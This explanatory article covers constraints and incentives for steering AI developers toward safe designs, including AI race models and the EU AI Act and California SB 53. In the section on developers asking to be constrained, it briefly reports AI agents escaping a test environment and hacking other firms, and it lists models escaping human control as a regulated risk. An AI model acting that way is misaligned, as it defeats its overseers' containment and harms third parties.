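# Extrinsic measures for promoting beneficial AI: constraints, incentives and the compliance problem

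## What extrinsic measures are

Extrinsic measures for promoting beneficial AI are rules, rewards and penalties that outsiders impose on AI developers so that they will choose safe and socially useful designs, even if they would prefer others. A developer is any person, team or company that designs and builds AI systems, and "beneficial AI" means AI whose designers aim at safety and the good of society. Examples of extrinsic measures include a law against selling unsafe models and a research grant limited to projects with a safety plan. Teaching engineers to care about safety is not an extrinsic measure, because it works by changing what they want.

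### Baum's framework

Seth Baum set out the idea in a short paper, *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, which he circulated as a working paper of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Baum, 2016) and then published in *AI & Society* (Baum, 2017). He co-founded the institute and has directed it since 2011, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Baum separates the technical challenge of finding safe and beneficial designs from the social challenge of getting developers to use them. He focuses on the social challenge because a safe design protects nobody if the companies that sell AI leave it out. In his judgement, the field at the time worked mainly on making AI more capable, with little regard to its effects on society.

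He divides ways to meet the social challenge into two types. Extrinsic measures use constraints or incentives to get researchers to choose beneficial designs "even if they do not want to". Intrinsic measures aim to make researchers want such designs, for example by cultivating social norms in AI communities, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, or stigmatizing AI that is not beneficial.

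Earlier writers on AI risk mostly divided the subject differently. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. They sorted these into proposals for society, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and internal designs that would make an AGI safe. Their "external constraints" apply to the AGI itself, whereas Baum's apply to the people who build it, so all of his measures would fall under their proposals for society, along with the regulation of research. They counted regulation among the most promising medium-term responses. They also insisted that a solution must cover most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, since a few safe ones do not remove the danger. That is a reason to take extrinsic measures seriously,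 because persuasion may well win over most developers but miss the few whose AGIs would be dangerous.

Baum thought existing work focused heavily on extrinsic measures. One of his examples was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which lists research that could help to maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. His contribution was to ask how all such measures affect the motives of the people subject to them.

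The words "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" come from psychology, where they describe motives. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) gives the usual definitions, in which a person has an intrinsic motive for an activity that is enjoyable in itself and an extrinsic motive when the aim is a separable outcome, such as pay. Baum applies the words to measures instead, and calls a measure intrinsic if it tries to change what people want and extrinsic if it does not. The two uses can give different results. An engineer who adds a tedious safety check out of a sense of duty does not enjoy the work, so the motive does not fit the psychologists' intrinsic category well. A campaign that instilled this sense of duty would still be an intrinsic measure by Baum's test, because it made the engineer want the check to be there.

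Some measures are hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) includes among Baum's intrinsic ideas the use of "allies" such as car manufacturers, which want safe AI and have funding that AI researchers would like. But a researcher who pleases a car manufacturer to get its money is responding to an external reward. Stigma is also hard to classify. It is an extrinsic measure when it works as a penalty that people fear, and Baum classes social sanctions as extrinsic, though he adds that they can also cultivate norms. It seems best to use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to describe two ways a measure can work, since a single measure can work in both.

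### Who can impose them

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper lists government regulations and institutional policies as the common forms of extrinsic measures. Other groups can impose them too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists governments, philanthropists, industry and consumers as sources of economic incentives alone. For example, a funder can withhold a grant, a hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system that hasn't been independently tested, and an employer can make a safety review a condition of a bonus.

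Whether a measure is extrinsic depends on whom one counts as the developer. A company's rule that no team may release a model without a review is extrinsic to the team but not to the company, which made the rule and can drop it at any time.

An extrinsic measure must also be adopted by someone in order to steer developers; outside pressure alone is not enough. Partnership on AI (2021), a non-profit organisation, describes the choices of AI innovators as subject to constraints that the market, legislation and the norms of the field impose or fail to impose. This is a wider use of "constraint" than Baum's. A customer preference for fast models over careful ones, for example, would put pressure on developers, but it would not be an extrinsic measure because nobody adopted it to steer them.

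### Constraints and incentives

A constraint is a rule that requires or forbids a design or practice. An incentive is a reward or charge that makes a design or practice more or less profitable for the developer, who remains free to choose it.

Later sections also use the following hypothetical example. A developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion is about to release a new model. It can add a safeguard, a filter that detects requests for help making biological weapons and blocks the answer. The engineering work and the release delay would together cost $50 million, or 0.25% of yearly turnover. Suppose for now that the safeguard brings in no extra sales and that nobody in charge values it. Without outside pressure, the developer releases the model without the safeguard.

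A government that wants the safeguard in place has four simple ways to get it. The table sets the subsidy and the charge at $60 million each. It compares the developer's position under each measure with its position if it released without the safeguard and no measure applied.

| Measure | What the government does | Is release without the safeguard lawful? | Developer with the safeguard | Developer without it |
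|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Orders developers to build the safeguard into every model | No | Down $50 million | In breach |
| Prohibition | Forbids the release of a model that lacks it | No | Down $50 million | In breach if it releases the model |
| Subsidy | Pays $60 million to a developer that adopts it | Yes | Up $10 million | No change |
| Charge | Bills $60 million for a release that lacks it | Yes | Down $50 million | Down $60 million |

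The requirement and the prohibition differ in how they affect a developer that keeps its model in-house. Under the prohibition, but not the requirement, the developer may run the model on its own computers without the safeguard for as long as it likes.

The subsidy and the charge affect the decision equally, since each makes adoption $10 million better for the developer than refusal, but they differ in who pays. With the subsidy, the government pays $60 million, which covers the developer's $50 million cost and leaves it $10 million. With the charge, the developer pays the $50 million itself, and the government collects money only if the developer refuses.

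A simple inequality covers both. Let *c* be the cost of the safeguard, *s* the subsidy for adopting it and *t* the charge for leaving it out. Let *w* be what the safeguard is worth to the developer for reasons of its own, such as conscience or reputation, expressed in money. A developer that weighs these sums and nothing else adopts the safeguard when

*w* + *s* + *t* > *c*.

When *w*, *s* and *t* are all zero, the left side is $50 million less than the right. Incentives change *s* and *t*, and intrinsic measures change *w*. Constraints have no variable here because they remove the option to refuse, provided that the developer obeys.

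Baum warned that incentives, like constraints, can provoke a strong backlash, even though they leave developers free to refuse. In the United States, environmentalists long promoted taxes on pollution because industry disliked constraints, but industry has largely avoided the taxes as well.

### From reluctance to enforcement

Baum gives the reasoning that leads from extrinsic measures to enforcement in two sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

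1. A beneficial design does good only if developers use it.
2. Developers who would choose the design unprompted need no measure to make them do so.
3. Whoever imposes a measure therefore assumes that at least some developers would not choose it.
4. A developer who would not choose the design has a motive to evade the measure, whether by hiding a breach or by complying only in appearance.
5. The measure therefore needs some way of securing compliance and some way of punishing those who do not comply.

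The steps hold up well if "would not choose" describes the decision and not anyone's feelings. Everyone at the hypothetical developer might approve of the safeguard and still vote against it, because resources that go into speed cannot go into safety, as researchers at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy observe of the race to build AGI. Baum's own phrase, that designers "do not want to choose beneficial designs", suggests something closer to hostility, which the argument does not need.

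It concludes that a rule is hard to make effective when developers may gain by breaking it and breaches are hard to see or punish. The following sections call this the compliance problem. Incentives face the same problem in a different form. A developer has a reason to claim that the safeguard is there whether it would owe $60 million for leaving it out or receive $60 million for including it. If the government offers the payment, someone must check the safeguard before the money is paid.

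According to Baum, the amount of enforcement an extrinsic measure needs depends partly on AI developers. He calls the reactions a measure causes within AI communities its "intrinsic aspects", and they can determine whether it succeeds. A rule may need almost no policing if people welcome it, as with laws that tell dog owners to clean up after their dogs, but a resented rule may make things worse, as some people expect a ban on flag burning would.

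In the inequality, the claim is that *s* and *t* can change *w*. Suppose a more conscientious developer values the safeguard at $60 million, so it would pay the $50 million cost with no measure in place. The government then introduces a $40 million charge for releases without the safeguard, aimed at more reluctant companies. If the developer's staff take the charge as an accusation, or conclude that the safeguard is worth only $40 million, *w* might fall to $5 million. The left side would then be $45 million, which is less than the cost, so the developer would pay the charge instead of adding a safeguard it would have added without the charge. If the staff had taken the charge as confirmation that the safeguard matters, *w* would have stayed the same or risen.

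These figures show that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens, and Baum could not say either. He found little prior research on promoting beneficial AI and drew his examples from other fields, mainly environmental protection, so his claim about AI developers was an inference by analogy. Everitt, Lea and Hutter state it more strongly, presenting him as wary of regulation and as holding that intrinsic measures are more likely to be effective. In his abstract, Baum writes only that intrinsic measures are "at least as important" and that intrinsic factors "can determine the success of extrinsic measures". His position still allows for rules and charges that are designed with developers' reactions in mind.

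### Two hard cases

Constraints and incentives are easier to tell apart in theory than in practice. Suppose the government forbids release without the safeguard, and a developer that breaks the rule is certain to pay a $5 million fine. The rule is a constraint, but the developer saves $45 million by breaking it. If it thinks only of money, it will release the model without the safeguard and treat the fine as a fee.

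A larger fine would change what the developer does without changing how it reasons. A $60 million fine that was certain to be imposed would get the developer to adopt the safeguard for the same reason a $60 million charge would. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield therefore classify legal bans backed by penalties as "legal incentives", which is reasonable for predicting how a company that thinks only of money will behave.

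However, it loses the distinction between a charge, which is the price of a permitted act, and a sanction, which is a punishment for breaking a rule. A second developer, whose safeguard would cost $200 million, would pay a $60 million charge and release its model lawfully. If the government instead banned the release and set a fine of $60 million, the developer might well still release the model and pay, but paying would not make the release lawful. The government could fine the developer again or order it to withdraw the model. If the government never does more than collect the money, the ban is a constraint in form and a charge in effect. A description of the ban should include both facts, because the form determines what the government may do next.

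The opposite case is a subsidy that no developer can afford to refuse. Suppose the government pays $2 billion a year to any developer of this size that adopts the safeguard. A rival with the same turnover takes the money, spends $50 million of it on the safeguard, and has $1.95 billion left in the first year. It can use this to cut its prices by nearly 10% and, if its sales volume stays the same, still make the same profit as before. A developer that refuses the subsidy must match the cut or lose its customers. If its profit was $1.6 billion a year, matching the cut turns this into a loss of $350 million, which it can bear for a while before it has to leave the market.

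This is still an incentive by the definition, because releasing a model without the safeguard remains lawful. That freedom is of little practical use to a commercial developer, which could fairly complain that the government had imposed a requirement by other means. But the subsidy would still differ from a requirement for developers that do not depend on sales. A university group that gives its models away does not have to compete on price, so it can refuse the subsidy indefinitely, whereas a requirement would bind it too. If the worry is biological weapons, that group's model may matter as much as any company's, and even a subsidy this large would not affect the group.

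## Why developers may not choose beneficial designs on their own

The case for enforcement assumes that some developers would not choose beneficial designs without outside pressure. They could have at least four reasons: the harm may fall on other people, a careful developer may lose to a faster rival, the developer may not know of the risk or may dispute it, or the developer may care more about capability or profit. A measure that overcomes one of these reasons can fail against another.

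### Four reasons for reluctance

Economists call a harm or benefit an "externality" when it falls on people other than those who choose the act. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation but doesn't change it, because it does what he wanted and the harm falls on other people.

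Customers do little to correct this. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that buyers who know how safe a product is will pay more for a safer one, but safety failures also hurt people who didn't buy the product. Its example is a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars.

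The biological-weapons filter from the previous section is close to a pure case of an externality. Suppose that leaving it out adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the cost of the filter. If the developer expects to bear 1% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the filter is worth only $1 million to it. A $99 million charge for leaving the filter out would make the developer's calculation match society's. Korinek and Balwit add that the aim is to weigh externalities properly, which does not always mean removing them. If the filter cost $300 million, a developer facing the charge would leave it out, and on these figures society would be better off than if the developer were required to install it.

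Competition can stop even a developer that values the filter from installing it, because the work delays the release. A rule that binds only this developer adds to its disadvantage, so the measure has to apply to rivals too, or reduce what a developer gains by being first. *The Role of Cooperation* acknowledges that latecomers can benefit from the front-runner's research and often do better. When that happens, being first is worth less and the pressure to skip safety is weaker.

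A developer who does not know that a system causes harm needs information. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Ted, who wants a CV-screening system without racial bias and therefore removes race from its training data. The system infers race from names, addresses and schools, so its decisions are still biased. Because Ted already wanted an unbiased system, a duty to test it would have helped him more than a larger fine.

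Disagreement is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer has seen the evidence about the filter and puts the chance of an attack at one in a billion. Even if the law made it liable for the whole $1 trillion, it would expect to pay only $1,000, so it would ignore the threat of liability. A charge for leaving out the filter would still work, since the developer would owe it whether or not an attack happened. But the government would then be acting on its own estimate of the risk, and the developer's estimate might be the right one.

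Finally, a developer may know the risk, accept the estimate, stand to bear much of the loss, and still prefer the more capable system. A large enough charge should deter a company that wants profit, but it may not deter researchers who want the discovery for its own sake. For them, intrinsic measures and a prohibition backed by the power to stop the work look more promising. *The Role of Cooperation* treats companies as if they cared only about profit in order to study a bad case, but it considers that picture implausible and warns that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

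### A model of the race

Data on competition between AI developers are hard to get, so Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied it with a mathematical model. Teams race to be first to dominate some field with AI, which takes *W* rounds of safe work. A SAFE team incurs a cost *c* in each round and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE team avoids this cost and moves at speed *s* > 1, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. (In the previous section, *s* was a subsidy.) In each round the teams share a small market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The winner takes a large prize *B*, and teams that finish together split it. A team that ignores safety throughout loses everything with probability *p_r*.

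Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, reduce this to two strategies, always SAFE and always UNSAFE, before they add punishments and rewards. When the prize is large and the race short, *b* and *c* hardly matter, and the average payoffs per round are roughly as follows:

- Two safe teams get *B*/2*W* each.
- Two unsafe teams get (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/2*W* each. The factor *s* appears because the same prize arrives in fewer rounds.
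- An unsafe team racing a safe one gets (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/*W*, and the safe team gets nothing.

Two safe teams therefore do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > *s*(1 − *p_r*), which means

*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safety spreads is another matter. Han and his co-authors suppose that teams tend to copy those that are doing well. In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding up the payoffs against each type of opponent gives *B*/2*W* for the safe strategy and 3*s*(1 − *p_r*)*B*/2*W* for the unsafe one. Safety spreads when

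*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that teams choose safety on their own. Below 0.33, they choose speed, which the model also rates as the better outcome. In between, unsafe development spreads even though every team would be better off if all were safe. Han and colleagues conclude that additional measures are needed only in this middle region. By their accounting, imposing safety in the lower region would make things worse.

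The model can also apply to ordinary safeguards, where the risks are much lower, because the lower boundary depends heavily on *s*. If skipping a safeguard makes a team only 5% faster, the middle region runs from about 0.05 to 0.68. Han and colleagues found that in races with more than two teams, the middle region grows and the region where safety spreads on its own disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one team is unsafe and wins.

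The advice to leave the lower region alone is the least trustworthy part of the model, because the payoffs cover only what the racing teams win and lose. "Better for all" therefore means better for all developers. The 2019 paper also considers disasters whose losses the teams share, and including them does not move the boundaries in the short race. These payoffs still leave out people outside the race, such as the victims of a biological attack.

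The result also depends on counting payoffs per round. With *p_r* = 0.2, *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100, two unsafe teams can expect 8,000 between them and two safe teams 10,000. But the unsafe teams finish in 67 rounds, so their expected payoff is 120 per round, compared with 100 for the safe teams. Comparing payoffs per round is fair if the teams can go straight on to another race, or if people are waiting for a cure. If only the size of the prize counts, two safe teams always do better, and the region of conflict runs from zero to about 0.67 whatever the value of *s*.

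The model also assumes that all teams are equally skilled, that each knows how risky its conduct is, and that the race has a finishing line. *The Role of Cooperation* points out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. Han and his co-authors do examine very long races, in which the income from each round outweighs the distant prize. In these races, safety mostly spreads without help, and the chance of catching unsafe teams matters more than speed. They also find conditions in which policy should encourage risk-taking, though the objection about outsiders applies to that finding too.

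### Skill, enmity and information

An earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not assume that teams are equally skilled. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

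Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and the difference in value to it between winning and losing is *e* times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if this is above 1.

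Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. For *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

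More teams and more enmity generally make these races more dangerous. But when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win. The effect of information surprised the authors. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leading team sets its safety level by the size of its lead. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

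Both models predict that teams will take more risk than is good for them as a group, but they point to different measures. In the model by Han and his co-authors, the natural target is the speed gained by ignoring safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and steering research towards approaches where risk-taking gains little. Their result on information also suggests that a transparency rule requiring companies to publish how capable their unreleased models are could intensify the race. Disclosing whether companies follow safety rules is different and may have the opposite effect.

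### Developers who ask to be constrained

In 2026 many people at the leading AI companies asked governments for help in slowing down, which seems to contradict the idea of reluctant developers. Their open letter of July 28, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) gave a later figure of 1,324 and also named OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that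 OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went a little further after his company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other firms. He said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

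In a prisoner's dilemma, the situation mentioned in that headline, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. An assurance game differs only in that a player who is sure the other will cooperate prefers to cooperate too. The race model contains both games. The next table shows a team's payoff per round for *s* = 1.5 and a prize worth 100 per round at safe speed, again ignoring *b* and *c*.

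| Team's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if *p_r* = 0.6 | Payoff if *p_r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 45 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | 22.5 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma at 0.6, because the team gains by cheating a safe rival, and an assurance game at 0.7, because it no longer does. The change comes at 1 − 1/(2*s*), or about 0.67, so the middle region contains both kinds of race.

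In an assurance game, a team willing to be safe may still need to be quite confident that its rival will be safe too. At *p_r* = 0.7, safety is the better choice only if the team is at least 82% sure of this. A penalty of 10 per round, certain to be imposed for unsafe conduct, would lower that threshold to 45%. At *p_r* = 0.6, where the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of just over 10 would turn it into an assurance game, but the team would still need to trust its rival. The penalty would have to exceed 30 to make safety the better choice whatever the rival did.

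The timing of the assurance also matters. Han and colleagues tested a strategy that starts out safe and then copies the rival's last move. This reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it did not help in a short race, because a team that waits for proof of cheating has already fallen behind. Inspectors who report a breach a year later would do little to help a developer that followed the rules.

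Developers' calls for constraint do not show which game they are in. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a rule that binds everyone, because 50 is better than 30, but they would break it if they could get away with it. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the request in "Pacing the Frontier" as one for a verifiable brake, and verification is useful in both games. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and a company could do that in either game if it thought its rivals would carry on.

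A developer's behaviour after a rival commits itself is better evidence. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally and that Altman pledged to match this. That looks like an assurance game, although evaluators cost a company far less than a slowdown, and a pledge doesn't show that a company will comply.

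Staff have tried to supply assurance themselves. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging limits on military AI. They said the US Department of War was playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The signatories could tell one another what they wanted, but they could not bind their employers.

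### Do they want to burden their rivals?

A sceptic would say that established companies like regulation because it hurts their competitors more. The $50 million filter is a small expense for the developer in the running example, but it would cost 10% of annual sales for a rival with sales of $500 million. The larger company might support a requirement without caring about biological weapons.

Amodei has attracted this suspicion more than once. Quartz wrote that an essay he published in January 2026 also reads as "a positioning statement". Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter in support of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. In its own statement, the company called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models, but a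 crackdown on distillation would protect its products.

Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, does not accept the charge. She sees a man unusually close to the technology who feels obliged to say what he expects and admits where he could be wrong. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement of his character. The list of signatories to "Pacing the Frontier" is stronger evidence against the charge, since it includes employees of competing companies, and a slowdown would deprive at least some of those companies of a chance to overtake their rivals. But all the signatories work at companies building frontier models, and a limit on pace could benefit all of these companies if it kept newcomers out.

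When a company proposes a rule, its sincerity matters less than what the rule would do, because a selfish company can propose a good rule and an honest one can propose a rule that happens to entrench it. A government can examine whether the rule would bind the company proposing it, whether the cost to small developers would be proportionate to the danger of what they build, and whether outsiders could check compliance. It should also expect a company that backs a rule for commercial advantage to comply only while the advantage lasts.

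### Unwilling developers or possible defectors

The assurance game shows that extrinsic measures can be necessary even when every developer wants to choose beneficial designs. Each may prefer safety if the others choose it too, yet all may still race because none can be sure the others will. The earlier argument from reluctance to enforcement therefore holds if some developers might defect, or if the others fear they will.

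Fear of defection can be reasonable even if defectors are rare. If ten developers are each 95% likely to keep to an agreement, independently of one another, the chance that at least one defects is about 40%. If a single defector can win the race, or can release the model that helps someone build a weapon, that risk is serious and each developer has a reason to prepare for it.

Enforcement therefore has to make possible defectors expect a sanction that outweighs the gain from cheating. It also has to show willing developers, early and reliably, that their rivals are complying, because otherwise the willing developers will start to cut corners too.

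## Rules that require or forbid AI designs

A rule can deter cheats and reassure willing developers only if everyone can tell what counts as obeying it. Five parts of the text settle this: whom the rule binds, what triggers it, what it requires or forbids, which exceptions it makes, and who enforces it. A rule for the filter in the running example might read as follows:

> A company with yearly sales above $500 million that releases an AI model to the public must fit it with a filter that blocks requests for help making biological weapons. This does not apply to models supplied only to government laboratories. The health ministry enforces the rule.

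Each part of the rule can fail to prevent harm. The university group that gives its models away sells nothing, so the rule does not bind it. The rule also does not apply to a developer that runs a model only on its own computers. A thief who copies a model from a government laboratory gets one without a filter. The filter may also work poorly, and a health ministry without AI engineers may not notice.

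### Kinds of rule

A ban forbids a whole kind of system, such as any model that can give expert help with making a biological weapon. The regulator has to know that these systems do more harm than good, and how to define them. This is hard for biological weapons because much of what helps one person grow a dangerous virus also helps another make a vaccine. A developer could also comply with the ban's wording by splitting the work between two models, neither of which gives expert help by itself.

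A design standard specifies how developers must build a system. For example, the government might require every developer to install a particular filter that costs $50 million. An inspector can easily check that the filter is installed, but the regulator must know that it works and will keep working as models change. A developer that doesn't want to annoy customers could install the filter and set it to block almost nothing. The standard also prevents developers from substituting cheaper methods. If removing dangerous texts from the training data gave the same protection for $20 million, a developer would still have to buy the filter.

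A performance standard sets the required result and lets the developer choose the method. For example, a model might have to refuse 99% of the dangerous requests in a government test. The regulator needs a test that measures the real danger, and a model can score well and still be dangerous. If each reworded request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A developer could also train its model to refuse requests worded like those in the test but still answer the same requests when they are worded differently.

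A management-based rule requires the developer to plan for and manage its own risks. The developer would have to write down how its model might help weapon makers, then choose safeguards, test them, and revise the plan when something changes. The regulator doesn't need to know which safeguard is best, but it must be able to tell whether the developer is managing the risk seriously, because a developer could write a long report concluding that the risk is acceptable without doing much to reduce it.

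A duty to disclose only requires the developer to reveal facts, such as whether its model has a filter and how often the filter fails. The regulator has to know which facts would be useful and who would act on them. A developer might bury an alarming result in a 200-page report. Even a frank report may have little effect on sales, since most victims of a biological attack would not be customers. The report would be more useful to a legislature deciding whether to require the filter.

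Licensing bars a developer from releasing a model until the regulator gives permission, whereas the rules above allow release unless a rule forbids it. The regulator can make any of the standards above a condition of the licence, but the developer must then show that its model meets them, and the regulator must judge each model before the public has used it. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, a 30-day wait could cost the developer about $160 million in sales, more than three times the cost of the filter. Unless the licence also covers updates, a developer could obtain one for a cautious version and then make the model less cautious through weekly updates.

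### A ban on sexual deepfakes

Real laws often combine several of these kinds. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added the ban to the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The ban also covers video and audio.

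The ban applies to providers, who put AI systems on the EU market or into service, and deployers, who use them. A provider breaks it by supplying a system intended to make the forbidden material, such as a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs. A provider also breaks it by supplying a system built for another purpose if that system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

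For nudification apps, this is an outright ban. For a general image generator, it works more like a performance standard, because the provider may choose its safeguards as long as they are good enough. The law's recitals, which explain its articles, suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

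A government could copy this structure for biological weapons. It could ban models built to help weapon makers, and require adequate safeguards in any other model that could foreseeably help them. Useful biology models would stay lawful. But the meaning of "adequate" would be uncertain, and would change as the state of the art improves. A provider could exploit that uncertainty by copying its rivals' safeguards, even if none of them works well.

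The ban has many narrow exceptions. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make the material, so an accidental output is not a breach. The part on intimate images does not cover cartoonish pictures or edits that do not expose more of the body. The part on child abuse material allows for police investigations, and for testers who check whether a system obeys the ban, where national law gives them a defence. Providers may also develop the technical ability to generate such images, because the ban applies to them only when they supply the system.

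EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a European network of digital-rights groups, objects that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing Article 5. A rule made this way could still be a good one. But EDRi also criticizes the rule itself, because companies in the EU can still export systems that they may not sell at home. The ban therefore protects people outside the EU much less than people inside it.

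National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement, according to The Brussels Times (2026). On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission also used a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. This was sensible because the maker of such an app may be small, anonymous and outside Europe, while a regulator can easily find the company that runs the app store.

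### Risk management in the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies mainly on management-based rules for the most capable models. These rules apply to general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These include chemical, biological and nuclear disasters, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights and models that escape human control.

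The Act calls these "systemic risks". Article 55, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not specify which safeguards to use, though a voluntary code of practice gives some of that detail.

The developer in the running example would therefore have to consider biological weapons, but it could choose between the filter, cleaner training data and some other method. If it chose badly or claimed that a weak method was enough, the AI Office could request documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps. The office has held these powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. How well they work depends on whether the office can test a model about as skilfully as the company that built it.

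### Publication and reporting in three US states

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) takes a lighter approach, mainly requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it, as The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

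SB 53 binds "frontier developers", those who train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count.

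A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if so, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A smaller frontier developer must publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

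The law also covers unreleased models. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This partly addresses the risks that a rule triggered by release would miss.

SB 53 does not require the filter. If the developer promised in its framework to include a filter in every model that can help weapon makers, leaving it out would be a breach. Otherwise, the developer may release the model without one, provided it reports its assessments truthfully. It may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

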